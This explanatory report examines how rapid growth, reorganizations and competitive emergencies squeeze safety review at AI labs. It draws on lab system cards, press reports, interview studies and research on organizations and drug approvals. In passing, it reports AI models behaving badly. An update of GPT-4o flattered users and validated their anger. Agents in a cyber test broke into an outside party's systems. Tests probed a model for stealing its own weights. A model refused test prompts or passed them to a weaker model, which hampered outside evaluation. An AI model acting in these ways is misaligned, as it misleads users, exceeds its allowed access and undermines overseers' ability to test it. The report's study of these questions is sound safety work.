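# How Rapid Growth, Internal Politics and Competitive Emergencies Affect Safety Work at AI Labs

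## How AI labs review a model, and what can squeeze the review

In a safety review, an AI company tests a new model, judges the results and decides whether the model is safe enough to use or release. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) are usually called labs, and they do most of this work themselves. Nobody can tell from a model's design whether it can break into a well-defended computer or help someone make a pathogen, so the lab has to test it. Testing takes time, specialists, computing power and senior managers' attention, all of which the lab also wants for its next product.

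Since 2022, the leading labs, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, have gone through very fast hiring, repeated reorganizations and declared emergencies. How this upheaval affects safety review depends largely on who within a lab has time to do the work and who can withhold approval.

### From training to release

A lab first trains a model on a very large body of text. It then shapes the model's behaviour with example answers and with reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's responses and adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. Engineers save copies of the model along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints, and testing starts on these before training ends. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both described what happens next. Other labs may order the steps differently.

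Labs first run internal evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of automatically scored hacking exercises. Automatic tests mainly use computing power and can be quick. In August 2026, OpenAI needed only a few days of evaluations, plus expert assessments, to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an upcoming model named Astra, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

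Other evaluations need people. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models, gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease, and had independent experts grade the plans, according to the models' *System Card* (2026). A system card, or model card, is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its safety tests. In the April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that checking for unwanted goals and habits took "many hundreds of hours of expert time".

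Managers who allocate computing power can delay these tests by making the testers wait for it. The testers can delay a release only if the lab has agreed that a bad result blocks it. For example, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), evaluations of harm from malicious users could block a launch, while evaluations of hallucination and deception were used more to track progress.

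In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that engineers can fix the faults. The work requires scarce skill more than machine time. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 red teamers and people in related jobs in China and found that red teaming often starts once the product is finished and release is close. One contract red teamer recalled that managers, furious at the results, ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defending side to win. The interviews show that a manager can cut red teaming short, but they can't show how common this is, and none of them were about the four labs named above.

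Some labs also have outside organizations, called external evaluators, test a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements: outside teams run their own tests on early checkpoints, review the lab's methods, or supply experts who try the model on tasks from their own field. One methods review took several weeks. External testing also takes staff time at the lab, because employees have to set up secure access and answer questions.

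The lab also sets the terms of external testing. METR, an AI safety research organization, had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts require testers to get written approval before publishing findings about unreleased models, although OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, the company "may" seek outside input. An external evaluator can ask for more time but has no evident way to make the lab grant it. Testing after release is a poor substitute. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate the public Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

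When testers find a fault, engineers can train the model further, add a filter that blocks certain requests, or restrict who gets access. Further training changes the model, so earlier test results may no longer hold. OpenAI had this problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they may have made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Labs can guard against such surprises by retesting the final version, but this takes more computing power and specialists' time when both are in high demand. Retesting is delayed if engineers need longer for a fix, and whoever sets the launch date can skip it.

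The review ends with the system card and the sign-off. The card for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and the people who can write such a document could otherwise be testing. The sign-off decision follows the lab's safety framework, its written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do if it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, as OpenAI explained when it revised the framework in April 2025. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. At both companies, a few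 busy people have to absorb a great deal of material, and their attention can be as scarce as computing power.

### Why the testing window closes from both ends

The testing window is the calendar time between testers getting a model and the decision to release it. Its start depends on when training finishes, which can be later than planned, and its end depends on a launch date that managers may already have promised to customers or partners. If a lab plans to finish training on 1 March and release on 1 April, testers have 31 days. If training slips by two weeks and the launch date stands, they have 17 days. If a rival then announces a similar product and managers bring the launch forward by a week, testers have 10 days.

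Shortening a review tends to remove the slow tests, which are often the ones that depend on human judgment. More computers can speed up an automatic test, but a review cut to 10 days has no room for a two-week study with human experts or a second round of testing after a fix.

Labs get round part of this by testing early snapshots. In the biological and chemical red teaming of Mythos 5.1, participants generally used an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards, while the automatic tests for the most serious biological threshold ran on the final version. This split is reasonable, though outsiders have to trust Anthropic's description of the earlier snapshot as representative of the final model. Testing snapshots also means that a lab can truthfully give two very different answers about how long it tested a model, depending on whether it counts from the first snapshot or the last, which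 matters for OpenAI's shortened tests of GPT-4o and o3.

### Review before the lab's own use

A model can do damage before its release because lab employees use it for weeks beforehand, often as an agent that runs commands and edits files on the company's own systems. Anthropic used to allow internal use as soon as a snapshot had passed the checks made during training. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour testing window first. Only a small group had access to the model while staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Research leaders reviewed the findings and opened the model to internal use on 24 February 2026.

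The most concerning behaviour came to light only after that, in monitored use by employees. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. It said the check had missed them because the worst behaviour was rare and appeared in long working sessions that the automatic tests imitated badly, and because the 24-hour limit "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures". The company still thought the check was worth having and planned to repeat it. This is unusually direct evidence of how a very short window affects a review, since it comes from the people who ran the check and reflects poorly on them.

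By September 2026, OpenAI also had an evaluation that could block internal use of a model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring models in training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The same document announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models after agents in a cybersecurity test broke into an outside party's systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of development over safety concerns.

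### Bloat, shocks and emergencies

The words people use for trouble inside a company are often loose, and it helps to tie them to things an outsider could check.

Organizational bloat is growth in staff and management layers beyond what an organization can coordinate, with duplicated work and unclear ownership. Headcount alone does not establish it, since a lab can double in size and still have few management layers between its testers and top leadership. Better signs are two teams building the same thing, extra layers of approval between a tester and the person who decides, or a task that has had several owners within a year.

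A competitive shock is a rival's sudden advance that a lab's leaders treat as a threat to its position. The evidence for a shock is a dated event at the rival followed by a change to the lab's launch date, budget or rules. Rivalry can change a lab's safety standards as well as its schedule. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework left open the possibility of releasing a model that posed "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

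A code red is a company emergency, declared by someone with the authority to do so, that actually moves staff or projects to one stated goal. Use of the phrase in a headline is not enough. A war room is a smaller, temporary team that managers assemble to work intensively on one urgent problem. Neither is necessarily bad for safety, since a lab can declare an emergency over a safety fault. The effect on safety depends largely on what work the reassigned staff left behind and whether anyone took it over.

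### Five measures

Five things are worth recording about any such episode. They can vary independently, so a lab may do well on one and badly on another.

1. The length of the testing window, in days, with a note of which version the testers had.
2. Staff and computing power for safety, both in absolute terms and as a share of the whole. In a fast-growing lab the number of safety staff can rise while their share falls.
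3. Stop authority, the recognized power of a person or team to halt a test, a training run or a release. A written rule is some evidence of it and a case of its use is better. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alarm within 30 minutes. A committee that only recommends does not have this power.
4. Whether managers acted on warnings. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the measurements and user trials looked good, began withdrawing it within days, and later called the launch the wrong call. The warning was vague, and none of the testers had explicitly named sycophancy, so this counts as a missed warning but not as a clear one that managers ignored.
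5. Whether the lab published its results on time, which for a system card means no later than the release. Labs also correct cards afterwards, as Anthropic did with the one for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, so the version matters as well as the date. Some publication duties are now legal ones.

These measures track the chance that a lab would have noticed if its model were unsafe. They don't measure harm, because a lab can test a model for only three days and still release a safe one.

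### What different kinds of evidence can prove

Official reports are the best source for dates, procedures and test results, because a company that misstates them runs legal and reputational risks. They are most convincing when they reflect badly on the company, as Anthropic's account of its 24-hour check does. They are weak evidence of motives, and companies can choose what to leave out.

An authentic leaked memo shows what managers told staff on a given day, in words they did not write for the public, but it does not show that staff complied. The person who leaked it also chose which pages to release.

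Accounts by named people rank next. A reader can check whether the speaker's job would have let them see what they describe, and the speaker has a reputation to lose. These accounts are good evidence of what the speakers saw, but not of how common it was. Anonymous accounts rank lower because the reader has to rely on the journalist's checking. If several independent anonymous accounts agree on a specific event, it likely happened. A single one shows little more than that someone has made the allegation.

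Dates are the weakest kind of evidence. Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026, and its system card appeared six weeks later, on 7 April. An outsider can't tell from those dates how many people were testing the model in between. A short gap soon after a rival's launch also doesn't prove that the launch shortened it. Often one of the two dates is missing. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026, the planned release date was unclear (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so an outsider can't work out how many days the extra safety work added.

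Both named and anonymous accounts are also limited because people who leave a lab or leak from it are not a fair sample of its staff. Someone who thinks the testing is adequate has little reason to resign over it or call a reporter. Leavers may also have a grievance or a new employer, and they have no first-hand knowledge of what happened after they left. But the silence of those who stay doesn't show that they think the testing is adequate. They have salaries and confidentiality agreements to consider, and Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which raising an ethical concern at work became a personal liability.

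If ten of a lab's thousand employees criticize it in public, at least ten were worried, but the total could be twelve or six hundred. Their accounts are most useful where they include details a second source can confirm, such as the date of a meeting or the text of an order.

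## What research has found about fast growth and emergency work

Employees' accounts can show that something went wrong in a safety review but may not show whether fast growth or an emergency caused it. Decades of research on how carmakers, regulators and space agencies behave under pressure can help answer that question.

Four ideas from that research are relevant to AI labs. Leaders who feel threatened may take in less information and keep more decisions to themselves (threat rigidity). Urgent repairs can use up the hours meant for prevention (firefighting). New staff take up existing staff's time, which is the reasoning behind Brooks's law. People can come to accept departures from a safety standard because nothing has gone wrong so far (normalization of deviance).

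The evidence for these ideas is uneven, ranging from a computer simulation to one thoroughly investigated disaster. None of the ideas came from studying AI labs, so they are best treated as predictions to check against what happened there.

### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a threat to the vital interests of a person, group or organization has two effects. People use fewer sources of information, and decisions move to a smaller number of people higher in the hierarchy. Both effects push the organization towards the response it has practised most.

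Safety concerns can go unheard during a competitive emergency without anyone deciding that safety matters less. Suppose a lab's chief executive hears every week from the heads of research, safety, security and product. After a rival's launch, the chief executive starts meeting daily with the product managers and stops meeting with the others. A tester's concern now has to go through someone who is busy with the launch, and it may never reach the person who could act on it. If the company has grown by releasing products, it also has the most practice at responding with another release.

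Staw and his co-authors based their argument on earlier research, such as experiments on people under stress, and collected no new data. They made a good case that the effect exists but did not measure how strong or common it is in companies. More than forty years later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the research that followed and still asked scholars to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. This gap matters for AI labs because a rival's better model may frighten leaders at one lab but motivate those at another.

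*Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review written for emergency managers, concludes that habitual responses are sometimes effective but often fail against a large, new and unforeseen threat. A lab that finds a familiar kind of security hole probably benefits from a drilled routine and one person in charge. Central control can also speed up a safety decision, since an executive who has taken personal charge of a launch can stop it within the hour. But the executive has to hear the reason for stopping it, so the loss of information is probably more dangerous for safety review than the centralization of control.

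Growth can strain an organization even without an outside threat. Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues (2012), in *Managerial autism*, studied Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010, a period that included the global financial crisis. The firms' internal stress was largely independent of outside events, and much of it was positive. Several AI labs have been growing fast while rivals overtook them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether growth or competition led to a particular change.

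### How urgent repairs crowd out prevention

In product development, firefighting means moving engineers without warning to fix problems discovered late in a project. Managers widely agree that it is wasteful, yet many companies do it constantly. Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, built a mathematical model to find out why.

In a simpler version with invented numbers, a team at a lab has 1,000 working hours a month. Preparing releases takes 740 hours and planned testing takes 200, which leaves 60 spare. Release work and urgent repairs come first, and testing gets whatever time is left. Each skipped hour of testing lets through faults that take two hours to repair the following month.

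One month, a rival's launch creates 110 hours of extra work. The team covers 60 of them with its spare time and skips 50 hours of testing to cover the rest. The skipped testing leads to 100 hours of repairs the next month, so the team skips 40 hours of testing that month, 20 the month after, and then none. If the launch had created 130 hours of extra work, the team would never have caught up.

| Month | Repairs after 110 extra hours | Testing skipped | Repairs after 130 extra hours | Testing skipped |
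|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 80 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 160 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 200 | 140 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 280 | 200 (all of it) |

The extra work lasted one month in both cases and differed by only 20 hours, or 2% of the team's time. The outcomes differ because the hours skipped each month equal twice the hours skipped the month before, minus the 60 spare hours. If the team skips exactly 60 hours, it will keep skipping 60 every month. If it skips fewer, it recovers, but if it skips more, the skipped hours grow each month until it does no testing at all.

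To find the threshold, subtract one from the number of repair hours each skipped hour causes, then divide the spare hours by the result. With 100 spare hours instead of 60, the team could skip up to 100 hours of testing and still recover. If each skipped hour led to an hour or less of repairs, there would be no threshold, and any spare time would eventually let the team catch up.

Repenning's own model has the same structure, but its staff skip early planning, such as writing down what customers need. Testing in the model takes time but no staff. Repenning reports that the conclusions get stronger if testing needs staff too, but applying the model to skipped safety tests is still an extension of it.

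The simulated company launches one product a year and spends two years on each, so it always has two in progress. When staff are short, the product closer to launch gets them. Each product needs 180 planning tasks and 1,500 design tasks, and the staff can complete 3,600 tasks a year. The share of design tasks that go wrong depends on how much planning the staff did the year before:

Error rate = 0.1875 + 0.5625 × (share of planning skipped)

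Staff have to redo failed tasks, some of which fail again, so the total number of attempts is 1,500 divided by the success rate. With full planning, that comes to about 1,850 attempts. Without any planning, three-quarters of attempts fail and the total rises to 6,000. The 180 planning tasks save more than 4,000 attempts. A company that has stopped planning can't finish its work however hard the staff try, even though it would have plenty of capacity if it planned properly.

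Repenning then simulated a year of unusually heavy work at the company. Planning suffered temporarily when the workload rose by 20%, but at 25% it collapsed and never recovered, even though the workload returned to normal the next year. Those percentages depend on the numbers Repenning chose, and a real company might have a very different threshold or none at all.

In the model, the busier the staff are in normal times, the smaller the shock needed to push the company past the threshold. A company with enough people to cope even without planning always recovers, but it pays for so many people that good planning no longer saves it anything. A company that is short of people even when it plans well declines without any shock. A fast-growing lab can be this short of people in one department, because headcount can rise everywhere while the few people who design the hardest safety tests remain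 fully booked.

Managers have trouble learning from firefighting because its benefits appear before its damage. If they move engineers to a late product, it improves within weeks and everyone can see why. The damage appears in a different product a year later. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call this pattern "better-before-worse". They drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors, chemicals and telecommunications. One project manager described having to phone the boss every hour until a late prototype met its specifications. Repenning argues that managers also tend to blame poor results on lazy or undisciplined staff, then demand more reports and set higher targets, which take up still more hours. The 2001 paper's title comes from an interviewee. An article in The Systems Thinker explains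 the remark by noting that companies reward people who put out fires over those who prevent them.

In the simulation, Repenning's assumptions lead to a lasting collapse, and the case studies suggest that these assumptions are realistic. One manager said that the only thing "they shoot you for is missing product launch". Neither paper measured how often real companies cross the threshold.

Another doubt about applying the cycle to AI labs is that it depends on neglected work coming back as repairs for the same people. This does happen. OpenAI had to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, which took engineers away from other work. But a missed danger may harm outsiders, or go unnoticed for a year, without creating any extra work for the lab. The lab would then escape the vicious cycle, but its managers would also have little reason to restore the tests.

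### What new staff cost

Hiring people to relieve overwork may delay a project further. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this law an outrageous oversimplification, and he based it on his experience as a manager and some simple reasoning. New people need teaching, and the best teachers are the experienced staff who are already behind. Someone also has to divide up the work again, and more people then have to keep each other informed.

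In a hypothetical example, a safety team of ten hires five more people five weeks before a release. For the first four weeks, each newcomer produces nothing useful and takes up half of one colleague's time, and then works at full speed. The team loses ten person-weeks to teaching and gains five from the newcomers' only productive week, so it would have done better without them. With six weeks left, it would break even, and with twelve it would come out 30 person-weeks ahead. The example shows why hiring in the middle of an emergency can hurt the review of the current model but help the review of the next one.

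Growth also makes coordination harder. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a company of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs and a company of 3,000 has 4,498,500. Tripling the staff multiplies the pairs by about nine. This is an upper bound on how many pairs need to coordinate, because companies create teams and managers so that people don't have to talk to everyone else. If everyone works in teams of ten, the number of pairs within teams only triples, from 4,500 to 13,500.

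But the teams still have to work with each other, and the number of possible pairs rises from 4,950 among 100 teams to 44,850 among 300. Companies handle this coordination by adding managers, and each extra layer of management gives someone another chance to delay a warning or tone it down.

For safety review, the more useful measure is the number of product teams per evaluator. If 20 evaluators serve 100 product teams, each has to follow five. If the company and its product teams triple while the number of evaluators stays the same, each has to follow fifteen. A lab can avoid this by expanding its evaluation staff at the same rate as the rest of the company.

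Reorganizations do similar harm even when headcount stays the same. A tester who knows which engineer to call about a strange result can settle it in ten minutes, but after a reorganization may spend days finding out who is responsible for the problem. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research by Ali and colleagues that identified three main obstacles to ethics work inside AI companies: pressure to launch, the difficulty of expressing ethics in numbers, and reorganizations, which disrupted working relationships and the staff's shared memory of past decisions.

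Brooks's law applies to some parts of a safety review more than others. Ten specialists can test a model for ten different dangers in parallel with little communication, so adding people may help quickly. Interpreting an ambiguous result or repairing a fault takes much more shared knowledge. A lab that hires between releases also has time to train people, unlike a project that is already late.

### How a departure from the standard becomes normal

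The concept of normalization of deviance comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her account. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. For years before the accident, engineers found erosion on seals from returning boosters and documented it openly. Staff took each safe return of the shuttle as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable.

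The launch schedule for the space shuttle Challenger had slipped several times. Engineers originally had to show that a launch was safe, but the burden of proof gradually reversed, and by January 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued for waiting because the seals might fail in the below-freezing temperatures that were forecast. They could not prove that the launch was unsafe, and managers overruled them.

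Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the Challenger launch were competent people who sincerely believed it was safe, because over years of reviews they had come to see O-ring erosion as normal. Vaughan rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. If Vaughan is right, the sincerity of a lab's leaders is weak evidence that their standards haven't slipped.

A run of successes can leave a serious risk undetected. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, which few managers would have accepted, there would still have been a 38% chance of completing the first 24 without one. The safe record was stronger evidence against much higher risks, since with a 20% risk per launch, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been less than 1%. But a safe record is informative only if the next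 flight resembles the earlier ones, and *Challenger*'s last launch was unusually cold.

New AI models are designed to differ from their predecessors, so a safe record is even less likely to carry over. Suppose a lab cuts its testing window from 30 days to 20 because of a rival, and nothing bad happens. The lab may then give the next model 20 days by default, and shorten that further in the next emergency. Shorter testing can be sensible, for example if the lab has dropped a useless test or automated a slow one. To judge whether a cut was justified, an outsider would want to know whether the lab recorded a reason at the time, and whether that reason was more than that nothing had gone wrong so far.

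Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of 33 studies that found signs of normalized deviance in all five industries covered: oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it unlikely that NASA was a special case. The review doesn't show how dangerous normalized deviance usually is, because investigators mostly study organizations that have had accidents, not those that relaxed a rule without harm. Barkett and colleagues accept this limit for their own three cases, which are *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

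### Deadlines and drug approvals

The best measurement of how deadline pressure affects a safety review comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale. Congress set target dates for these decisions. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that no law forced the agency to meet them, but its power to charge drug makers fees had to be renewed, and Congress made renewal depend on how well it met the dates. The fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency planned to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008, so missing the dates would have been expensive.

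Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They studied 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, including 97 approved within two months of the deadline. Severe safety problems later emerged in 14% of those 97 drugs and 3% of the other 216. KFF Health News reported that the near-deadline drugs were more than four times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons or to need a "black box" warning, the most serious that a US drug label can carry.

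Those percentages correspond to about 14 of 97 drugs in one group and 7 of 216 in the other. The odds of a severe problem were thus 14 to 83 and 7 to 209, an odds ratio of about 5. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 13. Drugs approved close to the deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which came off the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

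The FDA objected to both the data and the interpretation. In CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said it would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse approval. The researchers rechecked their figures and at first stood by them. Later, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes the FDA had pointed out, but said the agency's records contained errors too. In the revised figures, which ran to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs classed as approved near a deadline had severe safety problems. Carpenter said the conclusions still held.

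The rate for near-deadline drugs barely changed, which is reassuring. But that group shrank from 97 to 88 even though the revised period was a year longer, so the corrections seem to have moved some drugs from one group to the other. With only about 21 problem drugs in total, moving a few can change the result a lot. If three of the 14 near-deadline problem drugs had belonged in the other group, the original odds ratio would have fallen from about 5 to less than 3.

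It is unclear whether the deadlines caused the problems. They may have led reviewers to rush, or to approve drugs they would otherwise have sent back. Carpenter described the deadlines as "stand-ins for pressure" to approve. But difficult drugs may also take longer to judge, so that reviewers reach a decision on them only as time runs out. These drugs would have had more safety problems even without a deadline. Both explanations may be partly true. The comparison also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner.

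The effect of deadlines could be larger at AI labs than at the FDA, because a lab reviews its own product and loses money by waiting, while the FDA does not sell the drugs it reviews. It could also be smaller, because a lab can change or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers within hours, much faster than a medicine can be recalled. The drug study makes it plausible that approvals given close to a deadline are worse on average, but its odds ratio can't be applied to AI.

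### What AI practitioners report

Direct evidence from AI companies consists mostly of what their employees have told researchers. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies involving people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" covers more than safety review, including fairness, privacy and making a model's decisions understandable, so many of the people in these studies have never tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

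More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put this work behind other AI development. Product teams often set the timetable and budget, and specialists had to fit their evaluations into the time and money left. Participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) said that unreasonable time limits had left them with superficial checks for bias when they could have done deeper ones. Managers assigned software engineers and data scientists to building models first. Leaders frequently resisted staff requests for work that would delay a launch or cost money. Some practitioners also feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking, and many studies linked understaffing to burnout.

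This agreement is impressive, but the three-quarters figure is a share of studies, not of companies. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, while 28 studies used surveys. Only three observed people at work, using contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies therefore provide strong evidence of what practitioners experience as a problem, but weak evidence of how many faults a longer review would have caught. The evidence is also mainly Western, as only nine studies included participants from Asia.

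Ren and colleagues add some of that missing evidence, since all 17 of their interviewees worked in China. Eleven described red teaming that began only after the software was finished, and four described red teaming that began just before release. By then, a serious finding may require engineers to rebuild something, which gives managers a reason to hope the red team finds nothing. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the defenders should win because that would save trouble later.

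The red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another organization the whole red team was four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company described how competition affected safety. The company did not want to be the worst in the industry at complying with safety rules, but it was content to be second worst, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and stricter safety would annoy customers.

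Some of the interviews suggest a drawback to the usual advice to bring testers into development earlier. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to attack it in the ways the developers expect. A lab that moves its testers into product teams might therefore learn about faults sooner but still miss the unusual ones. More than half of the interviewees had been red teaming for less than a year, so their accounts may describe new and improvised teams better than established ones.

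Conditions have improved in some respects. Deng and colleagues found that before about 2023, fairness testing often depended on individual enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. Later studies describe specialist jobs, regular procedures and, at some companies, documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast (2025), 26 practitioners interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 reported that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But the shortage of time and staff persisted.

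### Papers that apply disaster research to AI

Several papers published in 2026 argue that AI companies are repeating the mistakes that led to earlier disasters. They offer useful hypotheses, but they contain no new measurements from inside the labs.

Barkett and colleagues go furthest, arguing that the burden of proof has already reversed at the leading labs, as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution now have to prove their case. They cite other literature and the public resignations of safety researchers. Written rules such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly contradict their claim, because these rules make some releases conditional on safeguards. But NASA also had formal rules about proving safety, so settling the question requires looking at what a lab did when its rules conflicted with the launch date.

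Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, list organizational hazards that they consider widespread in the technology industry, including constant rush work and cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news. They use Boeing to show how past success can mislead. The company argued that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX needed less scrutiny because it had worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways. A lab takes a similar risk when it relies on an earlier model's test results to judge a new one.

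Kroll and colleagues also challenge the assumption that more testing means more safety. In their view, benchmarks and red teaming check only the model, whereas accidents arise from the way models, people and organizations interact. A lab could double its testing window and still be unsafe if nobody has the authority or incentive to act on the results. This is a good reason to record who can stop a release as well as how many days the testers had. Their objection is weaker for tests of specific abilities, such as breaking into computers, because a lab needs to know about these before it can decide who should have access to a model.

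*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) draws on public documents and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its ethics review on paper but the review has little effect on decisions. The proposed causes include shorter development cycles and overlapping responsibilities between legal, engineering and policy teams. All four companies had already been in public disputes over how they governed AI. The comparison can't show that competition was the cause because it includes no company that faced the same competition and kept a strong review. Public documents also rarely reveal whose objection was overruled. Frimpong acknowledges that some organizations may keep strong oversight under pressure.

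### When size and deadlines help

Growth can strengthen safety review. A company with several thousand employees can keep a biologist, a security researcher and an expert on deception on staff, which a company with ten cannot. Deng and colleagues report that startups find it harder than large technology companies to secure support for responsible-AI work. In one study they reviewed, by Crockett and colleagues (2021), people at startups and small businesses knew they should check their models for bias but had little room to do so while struggling to survive. An engineer interviewed by Ren and colleagues believed that industry leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could afford to put more staff and computing power into security, while companies trying to catch up aimed only to avoid mistakes. This is one person's view of other companies, but it is consistent with Deng and colleagues' review.

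The leading AI labs combine features of both groups. OpenAI, for example, has the headcount of a large company but competes at the pace of a startup. Such a lab can afford specialists but may give them too little time.

Deadlines can also help. A tester can always think of one more experiment, and a fixed date forces a team to decide which ones matter most. Anthropic's 24-hour check before internal use had gaps, but it got about a dozen assessments done in a day. The FDA's deadlines were part of an arrangement that also paid for about half of its new drug reviews, so abolishing it could have meant fewer reviewers. Deng and colleagues also found that existing and expected regulation was a powerful way to persuade companies to invest in responsible AI.

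A deadline for test results keeps testers focused if the lab releases the model only after someone has judged those results. A fixed release date, however, leaves them less time to test when training runs late.

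## OpenAI's shortened tests of GPT-4o and o3, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, about a week with GPT-4o and "just days" with o3, according to press reports from 2024 and 2025. The people who supplied these figures were in a position to know, but they were timing different things, so the figures don't reliably show that testing time fell by about 96% in two years as OpenAI's models became more capable.

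### Where the three figures come from

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times that it had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources for finding and reducing risks. Criddle reported in April 2025 that some testers of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had less than a week, while testers of GPT-4 had had six months. Goldbach (2025) reproduced her report in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Criddle did not name the eight people or say how many of them supplied each figure. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeated Criddle's figures, so they add no independent evidence.

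The figure for GPT-4o is the best supported of the three. It comes from a July 2024 Washington Post report, republished by the Sun Journal. Three anonymous people described the rushed tests, and a representative of OpenAI's testing team confirmed that they took one week.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. More than 50 took part. This fits the six months that Criddle's sources remembered, but the experts tested early versions while OpenAI was still fixing the model. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, after testing several similar versions.

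| Model and release date | Reported window | What the figure covers | Outside testers' first known access | Known tests of the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Six months | Tests and repairs after training, mostly on early versions | Up to seven months before release | Internal adversarial tests four days before release |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks | About ten weeks before release | About a week for catastrophic risks |
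| o3, 16 April 2025 | "Just days" | The time some staff and outside testers had | At least 15 days before release | Automated tests and some outside testing, length unpublished |

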